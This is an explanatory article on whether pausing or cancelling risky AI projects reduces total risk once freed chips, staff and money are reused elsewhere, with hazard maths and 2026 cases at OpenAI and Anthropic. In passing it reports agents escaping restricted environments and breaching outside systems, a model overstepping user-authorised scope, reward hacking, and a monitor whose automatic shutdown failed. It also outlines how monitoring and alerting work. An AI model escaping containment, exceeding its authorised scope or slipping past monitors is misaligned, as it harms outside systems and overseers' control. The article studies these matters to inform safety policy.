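# Does Halting a Risky AI Project Reduce Total Risk When Its Resources Are Reallocated?

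## How can halting one project leave total risk unchanged?

AI developers sometimes stop a project, such as a training run for a new model, a line of research or a product, before finishing it because they have come to think it too dangerous. The halt is a pause if the developer plans to resume the work and a cancellation otherwise. For instance, by the end of July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

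When a company halts a project, its resources remain available for other work. The company has already bought or leased the chips, so it keeps them running. The researchers still have jobs, and the money set aside for the training run stays in a budget until somebody spends it on something else. If the new work is about as dangerous as the halted project, total risk stays roughly the same.

Halting a project frees its chips, staff, money and safety budget. When these freed resources move to other work in the same organisation, this is called displacement. A halt can also increase risky activity at other organisations, for example by giving a competitor a reason to hurry, and this is called leakage. A halt lowers total risk only if displacement and leakage together add less risk than the halt removes.

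### What the chips can do instead

The resource that matters most here is compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train and operate AI models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a leading developer's compute into three uses. Capability work trains stronger models and looks for better training methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. The third use, inference, is running a trained model, mostly for paying customers. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so the three shares always add up to the total.

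Gan's reference case assumes that a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability work, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. These shares are modeling assumptions, not data from a real company. If such a developer stopped all capability work, it would free ten times as much compute as its safety researchers had been using.

Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic, another leading developer, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. A company in that position is unlikely to leave freed chips idle for long. However, Anthropic also warns in the filing that it might end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A data centre built for training could be one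 example, so the pool may be less fungible than the phrase suggests.

Developers could still leave the chips idle. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a rule that would reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers. A minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause on capability progress, and any compute that customers did not use would have to sit idle. A forum post on planning for a slowdown, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, lists whether developers should redirect compute to safety work as an open question.

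### Compared with what?

How long one must keep counting risk after a halt depends on whether the project is paused or cancelled. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain research and development, other developers hear of it and stop related work, and everyone resumes only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Such a pause postpones the project's danger, which helps only if something improves in the meantime. Cancelling a project removes its danger permanently in principle, but in practice a company can start another model under a new name with the same methods and people, which makes the cancellation closer to a pause.

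To judge a halt, we should compare the world with the halt to the same world without it, both followed to the same date. Comparing the month before the halt with the month after can make the halt look worse or better than it was. Companies keep installing chips and improving models whatever happens to one project, so risk can be higher after a halt than before it, even if the halt helped. Risk can also fall for unrelated reasons.

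In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) applies the point about baselines to the question of when to build superintelligence. He writes that the choice is "between different risky trajectories", with no risk-free option. He weighs deaths from disease and ageing against the dangers of AI. One can reject that weighing and still accept that a halt has to be better than its actual alternative. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

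The risk a halt removes and the resources it frees both depend on what would have happened without it. If a developer would have dropped a project next month anyway because it cost too much, halting it today removes only one month of risk. Suppose the company moves its idle training chips to customers, and would otherwise have rented extra chips for them. Then the halt has freed the rent money, and we need to know where that money goes. The length of the comparison also matters, because if it ends before work resumes, a pause will look the same as a cancellation.

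### Hazard and probability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "risk" can mean the probability of an unwanted event or its statistical expectation, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. Gan's papers consider a single fixed event, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the probability is enough. A mixture of larger and smaller harms would require the expectation, though the accounting below would work in much the same way.

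The useful unit is the hazard: the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and their sum is the cumulative hazard, H. To turn H into a probability, cut the period into very short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is one minus the hazard in it, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those numbers, which comes to e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is whatever is left:

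P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the world got through the earlier months. This gap hardly matters for small risks, since an H of 0.02 gives 1.98 percent, but it matters a great deal for large ones, since an H of 1.386 gives 75 percent.

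### State risk and step risk

Danger from AI can come from having a model around or from building a stronger one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew the general distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates with time spent in some condition. The standard example is the risk of an asteroid strike, since the chance of being hit grows the longer we wait. A step risk comes with a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes step risks as spikes during or just after a risky event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. The size of the spike does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no presumption for or against delay, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* observes.

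Applied to AI development, state risk belongs to each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because each month brings new chances for people to misuse it or for the model to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk belongs to each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Gan writes capability as F, running from 0 to 1 over the period of interest. In the simplest case, with no pauses and no safety research, cumulative hazard is

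H = ∫ h(F) / v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where h is the state hazard per month at capability F, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of progress at that level. Speed appears only in the state term. A developer that moves at half the pace spends twice as long at each level and doubles the state risk, while the step risk stays exactly the same. This is an idealisation. A team in a hurry probably tests less on the way up, which would make fast steps worse than slow ones.

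Halting a project can leave total risk unchanged because the project may take the same step later, or another team may take it instead. A pause stops the project's step risk, but the models already in use continue to generate state risk. When work resumes and passes through the same levels, all of the step risk returns except what safety research has removed. Cancelling the project does not remove the step risk either if another team, in the same building or another country, takes the same step with the same precautions.

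### The accounting

All of this fits in one line:

change in total risk = − risk removed + risk added at each destination − risk reduced by extra safety work

The last two terms together give the net risk that the halt creates elsewhere. The offset ratio is that net risk divided by the risk the halt removes. At a ratio of zero, the halt keeps its full benefit. At one, total risk is unchanged, and above one, total risk rises. The ratio can also be negative if the extra safety work reduces risk by more than the halt adds elsewhere.

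Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt removes 2.0 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Half of the freed compute goes to customers, which adds 0.2 points because more copies of existing models are running. Another 30 percent goes to other capability work and adds 0.45 points. The remaining 20 percent goes to safety research and subtracts 0.3. Competitors see an opening and speed up, which adds 0.4. The net risk created elsewhere is 0.75 points, so the offset ratio is 0.375 and total risk falls by 1.25 points. The table compares this with two other ways of using the same chips.

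| Percentage points (all invented) | Mixed use | All to other capability work | Chips left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the halt | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Customers | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Other capability work | +0.45 | +1.50 | 0 |
| Safety research | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Other developers | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Net change in total risk | −1.25 | −0.10 | −1.60 |
| Offset ratio | 0.375 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

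In the middle column, the company stops the same project and could announce it in the same words, but total risk barely falls. If competitors had added 0.5 points instead of 0.4, the ratio would be one and total risk would not have changed.

Some of the entries depend on unstated judgements. The figure for customers is positive, but it would be zero in Gan's models, where state hazard depends on how capable the model in use is and not on how many copies are running. Zero seems too low, because if the danger lies in repeated opportunities for misuse or misbehaviour, more copies ought to mean more opportunities. The example also assumes that the risk from capability work is proportional to the compute it receives, reaching 1.5 points if it receives all of the freed compute. But returns to research compute probably diminish. Gan assumes that halving the compute in capability work slows progress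 only to about 71 percent of its former pace. On that assumption, the first chips to return to capability work after a halt restore more progress than their share would suggest, so the figure of 0.45 may be too low.

Halting one project could raise or lower the risk from other developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less to absorb and advances more slowly, which reduces leakage. But in the paper's illustrative scenario, where the follower is racing, capping the leader's monthly hazard lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe while raising the world's total probability of one. This happens because the cap slows the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous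 level of capability. The scenario shows how an offset ratio could exceed one, but it relies on assumed numbers, and no one has measured such a ratio.

Adding and subtracting percentage points is an approximation that holds only while the risks are small, because only hazards add exactly. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and assumes that state and step risk contribute equally to the cumulative hazard, H. Either half alone would give a probability of 50 percent, but the two together give 75, not 100. A high background risk also reduces how much any one halt can lower the probability. Taking 0.02 off H lowers the probability by about two points when there is almost no other risk, but by only half a point when the total is 75 percent. The remedy is to add and subtract in H and convert to a probability at the end. An offset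 ratio calculated from hazards does not depend on the background risk.

### What a halt leaves in place

The split of 50, 30 and 20 percent makes sense because chips, staff hours and money can't be used for two things at once. A chip serving customers, for example, can't also be training a model. But any number of teams can share a training method, a cleaned-up dataset or a set of trained weights (the file of numbers that makes up a finished model), and these remain just as useful after a halt. Researchers who move to the next project also take their methods with them, which may make an hour of their work there more productive, and more dangerous, than an hour of a newcomer's.

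Safety findings survive a halt just as capability findings do. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, so what researchers learn now lowers the hazard of every later model to which it still applies. A project stopped halfway may therefore leave behind better knowledge of how to build powerful models and how to control them.

Methods and weights developed before the halt would exist with or without it, so they limit the risk it can remove and should not be counted among the risks it adds. A developer that stops before finding a new training method prevents more risk than one that stops after writing up the method and saving the weights, which a thief could copy or the company could run internally. In the invented example, if 0.5 of the original 2.0 points came from existing methods and weights, the halt would remove only 1.5 points. The offset ratio would then rise from 0.375 to 0.5 with the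 mixed use of compute. If all the resources went to other capability work, the ratio would rise from 0.95 to about 1.27, and the halt would increase total risk by 0.4 points.

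## Where did the resources go when AI developers halted projects?

In the invented example, the developer split its freed chips between customers and research as if any chip could do any job. That is fairly close to true of real chips. Developers also hold them under contracts that make it very expensive to leave them idle, so we should expect most of the compute to be in use again soon after a halt. It is harder to find out what the compute is used for, because developers that halted projects in 2026 usually said what their staff would do next but rarely said how they would use their chips.

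### Can a training chip serve customers?

The phrase "a single, fungible pool" comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Gan also quotes Anthropic as saying it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The pool contains chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software written for one make doesn't automatically run on another. Anthropic has therefore built a coordination layer that spreads work across all of them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

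The choice of chips still matters more for some jobs than for others. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so one slow chip can hold up the rest. Serving customers consists of many smaller jobs that don't have to wait for one another. This difference seems to have mattered at Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 chips that Elon Musk's AI company had built for its Grok models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site's mix of chip types made it poorly suited to training Grok. Musk's SpaceX leased all of it to Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly to relax the limits on its paying users.

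Colossus 1 shows that chips unsuited to training can still be used, possibly by a competitor. A halted training run frees chips that already meet training's stricter requirements, so the developer can probably use them for another training run or for customers.

Leaving computing capacity idle would save little money. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a draft of the share prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80 percent of that was spending that Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay even if it did not use the capacity. For example, Anthropic owes Google the difference if it spends less than the agreed sum. Its agreements with Musk's xAI were more flexible, but most still required 90 days' notice, longer than the pauses described below.

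According to Anthropic's accounts, its compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61 million a day. If a halted project had accounted for a tenth of that cost and its chips then stood idle for six weeks, the idle chips would have cost Anthropic roughly $260 million.

It would also have lost sales. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, or almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. Additional chips would probably have brought in less than this average, but they would still have brought in some revenue because demand already exceeded supply.

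Gan infers from the same filing that freed chips would go to other research before they went to customers. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and keeps chips in research even when customers want more computing power than they can get, which suggests that it values research compute above the revenue it gives up. But the halted project may have been the company's most valuable research, and the next best use of the chips could then be worth less than selling time on them to customers.

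### The closure of Sora

In March 2026, OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video generator, for commercial reasons. The company had no safety reason to hold anything back, so the case shows what displacement looks like when a developer wants its resources for something else.

OpenAI shut down the Sora app and the service that let other companies use the model, and it dropped a plan to build the model into ChatGPT. Generating video takes many chips. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) says OpenAI did this because it wanted those chips for Codex, its coding agent, and for its business products, where it was trying to catch up with Anthropic. The Sora team moved to research on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hopes to use in robotics.

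Sam Altman told staff about Sora's closure on the same day that he told them about Spud, the codename of OpenAI's next major model. He said that OpenAI had already finished pretraining Spud, according to Heath, and The Information, a technology news site, likewise reported that the model's initial development was complete. Chips released by the closure therefore came too late for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. They could still have helped with later stages of Spud's training or with running the finished model. These uses have different consequences for risk, because further training could make Spud more capable, while running it would only make an existing capability available to more people.

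Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a licensing deal for Sora, but it abandoned the investment when OpenAI closed the product, according to The Information. A halt can therefore leave a developer with less to spend on other projects, which lowers the offset ratio.

If we count only the risk of an irreversible loss of control, a video generator was probably contributing very little, and a coding agent that can write and run programs contributes more. Closing the first and moving its chips to the second would then have raised total risk slightly. The offset ratio could be enormous because the risk removed is close to zero, so the change in percentage points is more informative when a company halts a project that was never very dangerous.

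### OpenAI's pause in August

Most of the safety halts of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents escaped restricted environments and entered outside computer systems. OpenAI's August pause was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause consisted of several stops with different starting dates.

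In July, after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each affected job and let some resume. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

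The best-known part of the pause concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. OpenAI disclosed on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had done no reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

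Meanwhile, smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, and any of these could have used the freed chips. OpenAI used some of the smaller runs to test its safeguards and to gather evidence that its models behaved as intended before it began the large run, so at least some of the compute was used for safety research. That share could be anywhere from very small to most of the compute.

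We know more about what the engineers did. While reinforcement learning was on hold, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. The company says the whole effort took substantial engineering work, came at great cost and delayed its frontier research. Investigating the breach took much less compute, since experts who spoke to Forlini put the bill for it at between $4 million and $15 million.

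The new security rules also temporarily made OpenAI's chips less interchangeable. Any job involving Astra had to run under the strictest level of isolation, and in mid-August a significant number of these jobs were still waiting for environments that qualified. OpenAI could use chips outside those environments to serve customers or train weaker models, but not to work on Astra. This affects the offset ratio because a developer that cannot immediately reuse its freed chips for its most dangerous work has to use them for less dangerous work or leave them idle.

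OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs into the secured environments first, so for some weeks safety work probably got a larger share of the compute available for Astra than usual. However, the pause had already interrupted many of those jobs.

### What monitoring costs

The August pause also led to a reallocation that continued after it ended. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models, use tools. For Astra, it went further and required monitoring of all tool use.

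Monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. When something looks suspicious, they pass the case to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

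OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. The share of the company's total compute is smaller, because not all of it goes to monitored inference. To use an invented figure, if a quarter of a developer's compute went to inference that needs monitoring, the monitoring would take 5 percent of the total, the same share that Gan's reference case gives to all safety research.

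If the developer takes the compute for monitoring from capability work, that work slows down. Out of every 120 chips, 100 do the original job and 20 run the monitoring, so a team with a fixed number of chips loses a sixth of its working capacity. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, progress would slow to about 91 percent of its former speed. The real effect should be smaller, because part of capability work is not inference and needs no monitoring of this kind. If the developer takes the chips from customers instead, capability work might not slow at all.

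Monitoring is a safety use of resources, but it protects against dangerous actions only while it is running, whereas safety research builds lasting knowledge. A developer that moved 5 percent of its compute into monitoring would lower the hazard immediately, but would have to keep using that compute for monitoring to maintain the protection. The same compute used for research might not lower the hazard for months, but could then lower it a great deal.

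### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's next pause was broader. After an agent got out of a restricted training environment on September 20, the company suspended training and evaluations of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The protection a developer gets from monitoring compute therefore also depends on whether the shutdown works.

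A suspension this wide frees other resources besides training chips. Developers use their best models to write code and run experiments, and the models can't do much of this work without tools. The September pause therefore probably slowed projects that OpenAI had not formally stopped and left them less able to use any chips that became available. If so, the pause's offset ratio was lower than that of a pause in training alone.

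OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that its fixes worked and completing more adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to break the safeguards. For the model that had escaped, OpenAI planned to start a new run with improvements to the model's alignment instead of continuing the old one.

In the terms used here, OpenAI cancelled the run but only paused the project. The compute it had already spent on the abandoned model was gone, and the replacement would need a similar amount, so much of the "freed" compute may have been needed for the replacement from the start. Repeating the run does reduce capability work, because it occupies chips that could have trained a stronger model. But the developer keeps what it learned the first time, so the second run may go better.

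A few days later, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

Shelving a finished model frees hardly any training compute, because the developer has already used it. It does free the chips that would have served the new model to customers, and these can keep serving older models. It also spares the public the state risk of a widely available model that oversteps its instructions. But OpenAI has already taken the step risk of creating the model, and unless it deletes the weights, it can still train the model further or use it internally.

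### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first halt was the narrowest. The company suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments after its models reached outside systems during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An environment is a set of simulated tasks on which a model practises. A developer can remove the riskier environments and keep training the same model on the same chips with the remaining tasks, so the compute need not be reallocated. This kind of halt could lower risk a good deal if the danger came mainly from the tasks, but very little if it came from the model's growing abilities.

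Anthropic also delayed pretraining a new base model, the starting point for later versions of its Claude models. Its October filing mentions a delay of more than a month, which the company used to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights and other intellectual property. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he attributed this delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any particular incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the start of pretraining moved from November to January, and that Amodei might postpone it again if progress on safety and security disappoints him. The two delays may overlap, but if they are successive postponements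 of one model, its pretraining is starting at least ten weeks late.

Anthropic said it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 of freed resources going to safety. The Sora team, by contrast, went on to build a different kind of model.

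Staff moves of this sort can lower the offset ratio in two ways. The people who move reduce risk in their new jobs, and the capability teams they leave have fewer people to use any extra chips. How much those teams slow down depends on their size and on who left, and losing a senior leader may matter more than losing several junior engineers. Some of the new work falls outside safety research in the narrow sense. Engineers who protect a model's weights make the model harder to steal, but they don't make it behave better.

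The delay probably freed very little money. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement, so a lack of cash was not limiting its other projects. It would also have owed most of its compute bill whether pretraining began in November or January.

Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and some of the chips it had meant to use for pretraining may have been waiting there for the new security measures. Others could have served customers or continued to train existing models. Demand was high inside and outside the company, so it seems unlikely that many chips sat idle for six weeks.

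### Why the chips are hard to trace

In its August statement, OpenAI gave the length of the pause, the kinds of work it stopped, the time limits for handling an alert and the approximate cost of monitoring. It did not say how much compute the paused runs would have used or what ran on those chips instead. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among training, research and customers even in normal times.

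Developers have more reason to disclose a pause than to disclose where the resources went. A company that stops a training run wants credit for its caution, and if it is selling shares, it must also warn investors about anything that might hurt the business. Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Investors are less interested in how a company used its chips during a pause, and rivals are more interested.

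Published accounts are too coarse to show where a paused project's resources went. If a company paused work that used 20 percent of its compute and gave all of those chips to customers for two weeks, the customers' share of compute over a half-year would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went to paying customers was at most 38 percent in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Gan. Nobody could detect a two-week pause against a change of that size, even if the company had moved every chip as promised.

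It is also unclear whether the developers themselves could trace the chips. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but it based the estimate on best-effort labels for one week of work. If it labelled a week during a pause in the same way, comparing the two weeks would give at least a first measurement of where the compute had gone.

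## What if the freed resources go to other capability work?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how compute allocations changed in the week after the company tightened its security rules for Astra on August 7, 2026. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease.

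These percentages imply that Astra's share of the compute fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI calls compute "valuable and flexible" and expects the same thing to happen whenever new controls restrict how researchers can use it.

In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs code during training, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. When OpenAI restricted one model, researchers could train others. They had fewer alternatives during the July shutdown because many projects shared the service.

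The 85 percent figure measures compute, not risk. If an hour of compute on the other models was only a quarter as dangerous as an hour on Astra, displacement restored about 21 percent of the risk that the restrictions removed. We also don't know how much of the work was capability work. Most of the compute for Astra experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures, so the restrictions may have displaced many safety tests. OpenAI doesn't say what the runs on other models were for.

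The danger of other capability work depends on what kind it is. A developer can start another frontier run, train smaller models, experiment with training methods, or build systems for a single field.

### Another frontier run

A frontier run trains a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. If a developer halts one frontier run and gives its chips to another, the second may produce a similar gain in capability and be about as dangerous. It could be safer if it has better security, or if the halted run had a fault that the second lacks, such as training tasks that rewarded hacking. It could also be more dangerous, because it now has more compute than the developer planned.

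A hypothetical calculation, not taken from any published study, shows how reallocation could either lower or raise total risk. Suppose that research speed grows with the square root of compute, and that a company splits its compute equally between two equally advanced projects. Each runs at a speed of √0.5, or about 0.71, for a combined speed of 1.41. If the company halts one project and gives its compute to the other, the surviving project runs at a speed of 1. The combined speed falls by 29 percent, but the surviving project is 41 percent faster and makes a year's worth of progress at its old speed in about eight and a half months.

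The halt reduces total risk if risk depends on the total amount of research, because it removes 0.71 units of research and displacement adds 0.29, an offset ratio of 0.41. If risk depends on how capable the most advanced model is, total risk may rise, because the company reaches each new level of capability sooner.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how steeply the danger rises with capability. The table covers only step risk over a fixed period, on the assumption that both projects start from the same level. The surviving project's risk is set at 1.00 in every row.

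| Danger of each further advance | Two projects | One project with all the compute | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.41 | 1.00 | −29% |
| Proportional to the capability gained so far | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Proportional to the square of the capability gained so far | 0.71 | 1.00 | +41% |

In the middle row, each of the two projects gets 71 percent as far as the survivor would. Each therefore accumulates 0.71², or half, of the survivor's risk, so halting one leaves total risk unchanged. AI Futures Project expects the risk of going too quickly to be higher late in the period when AI systems take over AI research. If that's right, giving one project's chips to another could raise total risk at that stage even if it would have lowered it earlier.

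The square root is an assumption. If research speed were proportional to compute, total research would not fall, and the surviving project would go twice as fast. If speed grew with the fourth root of compute, total research would fall by 41 percent and the surviving project would speed up by only 19 percent. If speed grows with compute raised to the power ε, and danger is proportional to total research, the offset ratio is 2^ε − 1.

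The example also applies the square root to each project separately, whereas Gan applies it to all of a developer's capability compute together. On Gan's version, moving chips from one capability project to another leaves the developer's speed unchanged, so the offset ratio would be one. Which version fits better depends on why the returns diminish. Two teams that test different ideas may learn more than one team with twice the chips, in which case halting one team would slow the developer even if the other got its chips. If both teams were testing the same ideas, merging them would slow the developer very little.

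The survivor's advantage could also grow. In Gan's scenario, the models at the end of the period do research ten times as fast as those at the start with the same compute, so a project that pulls ahead gets better research tools sooner. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that investment in compute leads to better algorithms. But their model rules out a "software-only singularity", meaning runaway progress in AI software without more compute. In such a model, the survivor would still benefit from the halted project's chips, but it couldn't accelerate indefinitely on a fixed number of chips.

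### Smaller models

A smaller model can usually do less than a large one trained with the same methods, so its state risk and step risk are both lower. However, OpenAI did not treat small runs as automatically safe. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. Those runs may only have been waiting for secure environments.

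The size of a training run does not reliably predict what the model can do. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI used less compute to train it, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The chips freed by halting one large run could train several smaller models, and one of these might use a better method and match the halted one.

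Small models also spread more easily. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models anyone can download and run on a personal computer are less than a year behind the frontier. A developer that publishes a small model's weights can't take them back when somebody finds a dangerous use for them. Moving from one large model to several small ones could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system but increase the risk of misuse.

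### Experiments on training methods

The training run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that OpenAI never released.

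In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this estimate with the compute spending that two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
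| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final training compute comes from a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. The OpenAI figures rely on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending. The split at the leading developers may also have changed since then, as reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training.

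If a developer cancels a final run that would take 10 percent of its research compute and gives the chips to its experiments, the experiments have 100 chips for every 90 they had before. On the square-root assumption, they go about 5 percent faster. That seems a small drawback compared with avoiding the step risk of a new frontier model, so cancelling a final run may remove a lot of danger for each chip it frees.

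But the other 90 percent of the research continues throughout, and its results remain usable. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. The developer that cancelled the run could do the same. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, a company that finished its experiments and then cancelled all its final runs would already have paid for nine-tenths of the work. It might also have a partly trained model to build on, as OpenAI does with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

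Some of the experiments would have served other models or failed, so the saving on any one project is probably less than nine-tenths. But failed experiments are useful too, because the next team doesn't have to repeat them.

Experiments on training methods tend to be less dangerous than a frontier run today but more dangerous later, because a better method can improve every model that follows, including models far more capable than the halted one. For this reason, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the EA Forum, favors capping all the compute a company uses for internal research over pausing training runs for six months.

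Experiments can also do harm immediately. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, so even a test of an existing model can cause a serious incident.

OpenAI's August pause may be an example of experiments using the resources freed by halting a large run. According to OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) dates the record to mid-August, when OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

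The timing does not show that the pause caused the record. The number had been rising throughout 2026, so a new record in August would not have been surprising anyway. OpenAI says the rise correlates with growing use of Codex, and that its compute has also grown a lot since 2025. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison discusses shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents climbing from about $150 in July to roughly $600 in late August. That increase could have produced more experiments even without a pause.

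The average number of experiments per active experimenter can rise without any extra experiments, for instance if engineers who run only a few leave to work on security. It also counts short and long tests equally. Weekly figures for the total compute used in experiments would be more informative, especially if they showed whether the total fell when the large run restarted.

### Narrow systems for one field

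A developer could instead use the freed chips for systems that do one kind of work, such as predicting protein shapes or proving theorems. Steering resources towards safer technologies is called differential technological development, an idea Bostrom proposed in 2002 in *Existential Risks*. The forum post *Differential technological development* explains that he wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

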